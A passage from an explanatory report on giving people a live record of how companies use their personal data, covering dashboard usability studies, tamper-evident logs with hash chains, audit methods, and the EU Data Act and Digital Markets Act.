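SPECIAL's log was meant to contain the legal basis and security safeguards for each event, in addition to the items in the table. The dashboard sorted data into four groups: what the person had knowingly disclosed, what others had supplied about her, what the company had observed, and what it had derived from the rest. She could use options beside each entry to withdraw consent or ask for correction or erasure. The dashboard then drafted the formal request and tracked the company's deadline. Raschke and colleagues wanted the dashboard to run on the company's computers, so that only the small portions of data she viewed would leave them, encrypted.

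*Usability testing report V2* (Milošević, Raschke and colleagues, 2019) describes a test of a later version with 18 people, most of them young, experienced with computers and interested in privacy. The participants imagined they were customers of YouShop, an invented online shop. One task was to find out why YouShop used their "browser data", which required clicking on that entry in a table to open a chart listing three purposes. Three people named all three purposes, three named one or two, and ten found none.

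Participants also had trouble combining facts. Most correctly answered that YouShop stored data in Germany and Australia, but half could not tell whether it processed data outside the EU. The dashboard's names for recipients, such as "advertisers" and "data-broker companies", were also unhelpful because participants expected the names of actual firms.

The charts changed whenever a new event arrived. This annoyed at least one participant, who wrote, "Why does it move? Make it stop!" A record can be up to date without changing while someone reads it, and a daily summary would probably have been easier to use.

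Some of the problems were technical. One participant did not see the "browser data" entry, and a server failure prevented eight from answering a question about YouShop's policies. The test is therefore better evidence against this prototype than against company dashboards in general. Milošević and colleagues concluded that the prototype was not user-friendly, and SPECIAL published *Transparency dashboard and control panel release final release* (Raschke, Drozd and Bos, 2019) eight months later.

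The version they tested also showed only labels, such as "browser data", because the log no longer contained the data themselves. Labels are less useful than the data to a thief, but also to the customer. Marta could learn that a shop had used her address, but not that it had the wrong one.

#### Seeing what brokers can get

A company's dashboard may show everything the company holds about Marta but not what it sells. Bonné and colleagues note that companies often already have an interface through which brokers retrieve data, and want them to offer customers the same interface, restricted to each customer's own data. Marta would log in and receive a token, a digital key that opens only her records. She could give the token to a consumer organisation, which would collect her data from several companies and present them clearly.

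The interface would include inferences. Suppose a supermarket infers from Marta's loyalty card that she has a child, and offers brokers the label "parent". Marta would see that label in the interface, even though it would not appear in her shopping history. The interface would not show how the supermarket reached its conclusion. It also might not show which brokers had retrieved the label or when, because it displays the data on offer rather than past deliveries.

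Bonné and colleagues expect the interface to take little effort because it copies an existing one. That seems optimistic for companies that send brokers only statistics about groups, since they would have to trace the statistics back to individual customers. The interface also does not show what the company does with data internally, so it would not have helped a driver whose account Uber's own software had blocked.

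#### Sending the program to the data

Databox avoids much of the problem by keeping data away from companies. A company sends a program to the box, and the program has to declare which data it needs and what it will send back. The user can accept or refuse. An energy adviser might want to know how warm Marta keeps her flat. A thermostat that takes a reading every minute produces 43,200 readings in 30 days, but the program could calculate the average at home and send back only that number.

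In 2019 the BBC used the same approach for the BBC Box, a prototype meant to recommend programmes from data kept at home. The box can record everything that leaves it, but it can't track the average temperature after the adviser receives it. It also does little for data that arise inside companies, such as a phone operator's record of when Marta pays its bills.

#### Look-ups by Estonian officials

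The Finnish bank customer in *Pankki S* went to court to find out when and why employees had opened his file. Estonians can use a tracker to look up this kind of information for participating public databases at any time. If the tracker shows that a welfare office opened a woman's file on a day when she had no dealings with it, she can ask the office why.

The tracker's main weakness is incomplete coverage, because public bodies have to connect their databases to it and many had not done so years after it started in 2017. An empty page can therefore mean either that nobody looked at the person's data or that the database is not connected. Some searches, such as those in a criminal investigation, may also have to stay hidden for a time.

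### A minimal design

A useful record would need fewer features than SPECIAL's dashboard. For each event, the company would log the time, the type of data, the purpose, the recipient and any decision the data affected. People would need a secure way to open their own entries. Later changes to the log would have to be detectable, and an outside auditor would check the log.

The table continues event 3 from Marta's phone log, in which the weather app contacted an advertising network. The first row contains everything her phone could record. The other rows are invented entries from the companies' servers.

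| Event | Time | Recorded by | Data | Purpose | Recipient | Decision affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Monday, 08:00:04 | Marta's phone | Unknown, 2,100 bytes | Unknown | Advertising network | Unknown |
| 3a | Monday, 08:00:04 | Advertising network | Location, phone's advertising identifier | Choosing an advertisement | None | Advertisement for a furniture shop |
| 3b | Monday, 08:00:05 | Advertising network | Location | Adding to her location history | None | None |
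| 3c | 12 days later | Advertising network | Inference "recently moved" | Sale | Data broker | None |
| 3d | 19 days later | Data broker | "Recently moved" | Sale | Home insurer | None |
| 3e | 20 days later | Home insurer | "Recently moved" | Setting a price | None | Quote of €155 instead of €140 |

With these entries, Marta could connect a message from her weather app to a higher insurance quote nearly three weeks later. No tool on her phone could show this connection, and neither could an explanation from the insurer alone, because the insurer might not know where the broker got the label. She could then ask the insurer to justify charging people who have recently moved €15 more, since the log would not contain that justification.

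The advertising network can't fill in the last column for the insurer, because in event 3c it doesn't know who will buy the label. Each company therefore has to log its own decisions and note the number of the event that supplied the data. If every company used the same number for Marta, they could combine their files on her. It would be safer to create a new number for each transfer, shared only with the sender, the recipient and Marta's own software. Her software could then link the transfers.

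#### Logging in without an account

Marta can use her customer account to open the insurer's log, but she has never had an account with the advertising network. If the network asked for her passport, it would learn the name of someone it had known only as an advertising identifier.

The weather app could instead attach a random secret code to each message and leave a copy on Marta's phone. Anyone who presents the code could open the entries that followed from that message, so the network could answer her without learning her name. This would not work for a credit agency that received her records from a mail-order shop, because none of her devices was involved. The agency would have to check her identity as it does for an ordinary access request.

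#### Showing that someone changed the log

A company that controls its own log could delete event 3c before Marta looks. A common protection is a hash chain, which gives every entry a code calculated from its content and the previous entry's code:

code of this entry = H(this entry, code of the previous entry)

H is a fixed calculation that anyone can repeat. In a toy version where each entry is a number, H multiplies the previous code by 7, adds the new entry and keeps the last two digits. Starting from 0, entries of 12, 30 and 45 produce the codes 12, 14 and 43. If the company changes the second entry from 30 to 31, the last two codes become 15 and 50. If it deletes the second entry, the final code becomes 29.

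The toy version is easy to cheat because many different entries give the same two digits. Real systems use functions for which nobody knows a practical way to find a second entry with the same code.

The company could still alter an entry and recalculate every code after it, so it has to send the latest code to someone else regularly, for example to an auditor each evening. If the auditor received 43 on Monday and the same entries give 50 on Friday, the company has changed the log. The auditor needs only the code for this comparison, not Marta's data.

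#### Finding events that the company never logged

A hash chain can't detect a sale that the company never recorded. This is the most serious weakness of any record a company keeps about itself, so an auditor has to look for missing events elsewhere.

An auditor could check the advertising network's log against invoices. If a broker paid the network for two million profiles in March, the log should contain two million matching transfers. The auditor could also sign up invented customers, each with an email address used nowhere else. If a furniture shop sends advertising to one of those addresses, the log should show how the shop got the address. Finally, the auditor could compare the network's log with the broker's, since every sale by the network should appear as a purchase by the broker. This comparison would miss any sale that both companies leave out.

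If the auditor has an independent source, such as records of outgoing traffic, they could check a random sample of transfers instead of every one. If the company omits 1 percent of transfers from its live records, the chance that a sample of 300 contains none of the omitted ones is 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5 percent, so the auditor would have about a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. If the company omits only one transfer in 10,000, a sample of 300 would nearly always miss the omissions.

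Bonné and colleagues suggest certificates modelled on those for information security, which companies obtain by passing a standard audit. Such certificates need outside supervision, because auditors may hesitate to fail a company that pays them. The TRUSTe privacy seals illustrate the risk, since their holders typically had less protective policies than other companies.

### Live data from connected products

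The EU's Data Act of 2023 comes closest to requiring a live feed. It covers connected products, which EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)68* defines as items that collect data about their use or surroundings and can transmit that data. Examples include cars, fitness trackers and smart thermostats. A server that mainly processes other people's data is not a connected product.

If Marta can't read the data directly from her thermostat, Article 4, as published on EUR-Lex, lets her request them from the "data holder", usually the manufacturer. The manufacturer must supply them free of charge and at the same quality it has. Where relevant and technically feasible, it must do so "continuously and in real-time". She can also have the data sent to another company, such as an energy adviser. That company may use them only for purposes she has agreed to, and may not profile her unless the service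 she chose requires it.

Under the Data Act, Marta can't have her thermostat's data sent to a "gatekeeper", one of the largest platforms. Small manufacturers are generally exempt from the duty to supply data. If the thermostat also reveals when her flatmate is at home, Marta needs a legal ground under the GDPR to receive the flatmate's data.

#### The design duty since September 2026

These rights have applied since 12 September 2025. Article 3(1) also requires manufacturers to design products so that users can get the data easily and securely by default and, where relevant and technically feasible, directly. EdLaw's *Entry into force and application* confirms that this duty covers products placed on the market after 12 September 2026.

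A product is placed on the market when someone first supplies it there, which can be long before a customer buys it. If the manufacturer delivered Marta's thermostat to a shop in August and she bought it in December, the design duty does not apply to it. She can still request the data from the manufacturer. Older products will stay in homes for many years, so direct access will spread slowly.

#### Data without their uses

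Suppose Marta's thermostat sends the manufacturer the temperature and the times when someone adjusts the heating. The manufacturer infers that nobody is home on weekday mornings and sells this conclusion to a marketing firm. Under the Data Act, Marta could receive every temperature reading as it is recorded. She would not receive the conclusion, because the Act's recitals exclude information that a company derives from the readings through additional investment, such as in its own complex algorithms. The Act also doesn't entitle her to a record of the sale.

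The manufacturer needs a contract with the user to use non-personal data, and it may pass such data to others only to fulfil that contract. Before signing, it must state what it expects to use the data for. This advance notice has the same weakness as a privacy notice. To see the conclusion about weekday mornings, Marta would have to send an access request under the GDPR.

The Act also lets the manufacturer log Marta's access to her data only as needed to answer her requests and keep its systems secure. Otherwise, a company could use these logs to see which customers are checking up on it.

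#### Trade secrets and the Digital Omnibus

In exceptional circumstances, a manufacturer can currently refuse to supply data containing trade secrets if it shows that disclosure is highly likely to cause serious economic damage despite the agreed safeguards. The Digital Omnibus would make refusal easier. Greenberg Traurig's *EU Digital Omnibus Package Proposes Amendments to Data Act* describes a Council compromise that removes the words "exceptional circumstances" and requires only that damage be "likely".

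The Omnibus would also let a manufacturer refuse a request if there is a high risk that its secrets will reach companies from countries with weaker protection. The Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a June draft, includes EU companies that such firms control. If Marta wanted her thermostat data sent to an app whose owner is based outside the EU, the manufacturer might use this ground. It would still have to judge each request individually, give written reasons and notify the authority.

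The June draft leaves the right to continuous access and the design duty unchanged. The amendment is more likely to affect detailed technical data, such as data from a car's engine, than room temperatures, which are very unlikely to be trade secrets. The Council's final position of October may differ from the draft, and Parliament could resist. An opinion drafted in June for the European Parliament's legal affairs committee (2026) would keep refusal as a last resort, after technical and contractual safeguards.

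### Continuous access to the largest platforms

The EU's Digital Markets Act applies to gatekeepers, including Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, for the services that the European Commission has designated. Article 6(9) requires them to give users effective and free portability of their data, including "continuous and real-time access". The right covers data that users provided or generated by using the service, and users can also authorise another company to receive it.

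Marta could use it to send her searches or video history continuously to a program of her choice. This is more than a GDPR copy, which she would have to request again whenever she wanted newer data. But the stream would show only her activity on the platform, without showing how the platform used that data. For example, it could include the 40 videos she watched on Sunday but omit the label "looking for a new flat" that the platform derived from them.

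Article 15 of the Digital Markets Act requires gatekeepers to give the Commission an independently audited description of their techniques for profiling consumers and to publish an overview. Ordinary company dashboards lack such an audit. However, the description covers the techniques in general, so Marta can't look up her own profile in it. The Act requires a live stream for individuals and an outside audit for profiling, but doesn't combine them in one record.

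### Is a live record worth the cost and risk?

Storing the records would probably cost less than adapting old software to produce them. If a company logged 50 events a day for each of its 10 million customers, at 300 bytes per event, it would produce 150 gigabytes a day, or about 55 terabytes a year, which is manageable for a company of this size. Adapting the software would be harder, because a customer database may not record why an employee or program read a file. The company could start with transfers to other companies and significant decisions, which are rarer than internal uses and matter more to customers.

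The log would also attract thieves. Even without addresses or bank balances, it could reveal that a debt collector or an addiction clinic had received someone's data. Bonné and colleagues acknowledge that a watchdog organisation holding data from many companies would be a further target. Raschke and colleagues accept the added security risk only if the dashboard improves people's privacy enough to justify it. Keeping the log on the company's own systems and storing labels instead of data would limit the damage from a theft. Deleting entries early would also help, but if the broker deleted its entries after two weeks, the log could no longer be used to trace data from the weather app to the insurance quote.

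A complete log would be too long for most people to read. At 50 events a day, Marta would have more than 18,000 entries a year from one company. Raschke and colleagues warned from the start that showing people everything would overwhelm them. SPECIAL's consent screen, which let people choose exactly what to allow, had a similar problem. Of its 27 testers, 18 called it complex.

#### Software and organisations that watch for her

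Software could read the log for Marta. She could set it to report any company that receives her address for the first time and any decision that costs her money. In the example, the software would ignore events 3a to 3d and alert her to the higher quote in event 3e. It could then trace the entries back to the weather app. A standard record format would matter more than an attractive dashboard, because the software would have to read logs from hundreds of companies.

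Kiss and Sellung evaluated a related idea, a privacy assistant that helps people use their GDPR rights with fitness trackers and health monitors. They found support for tailoring the assistant to the user, grouping its settings and adapting its content. Their study focused on people's first steps with the assistant, so it doesn't show whether they would still respond to the assistant's messages after a year.

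A consumer organisation could do more than software on one person's phone. If 5,000 members shared their logs, it could notice that insurers charge more to people labelled "recently moved", or that a company had stopped listing a broker that still pays the company. Members would have to trust the organisation with sensitive records, but they could at least choose among several, which they rarely do with the brokers that hold their data.

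Someone would also have to pay for this work. The EU already regulates data intermediaries, neutral services that arrange data sharing and can help people exercise their rights. The Council's June draft would make their registration voluntary and let them offer other services without forming a separate company, because the present rules make it hard to earn enough. Looser rules might lead to more of these services, but one that also sells advertising would have less reason to criticise advertisers.

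Seeing how a company uses personal data is also easier than stopping that use. As the dashboard project TRAPEZE points out, an online shop does not need consent to use a delivery address for an order. A customer who sees this use in a log can only avoid it next time, for example by collecting the goods from a shop.

Where consent is required, software could refuse it on a person's behalf. The Commission proposed that people could set their choice about tracking once, for example in their browser, and that websites would have to respect it for at least six months. Berjon, in *A Real Digital Omnibus for European Competitiveness and Security*, considers such signals better for users and simpler for companies than repeated consent banners. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* reports that the member states rejected the idea in October, after Germany and France warned of harm to European business.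 Unless Parliament restores it, websites would have no new duty to obey a refusal from Marta's software, though the software could still alert her to a tracker.
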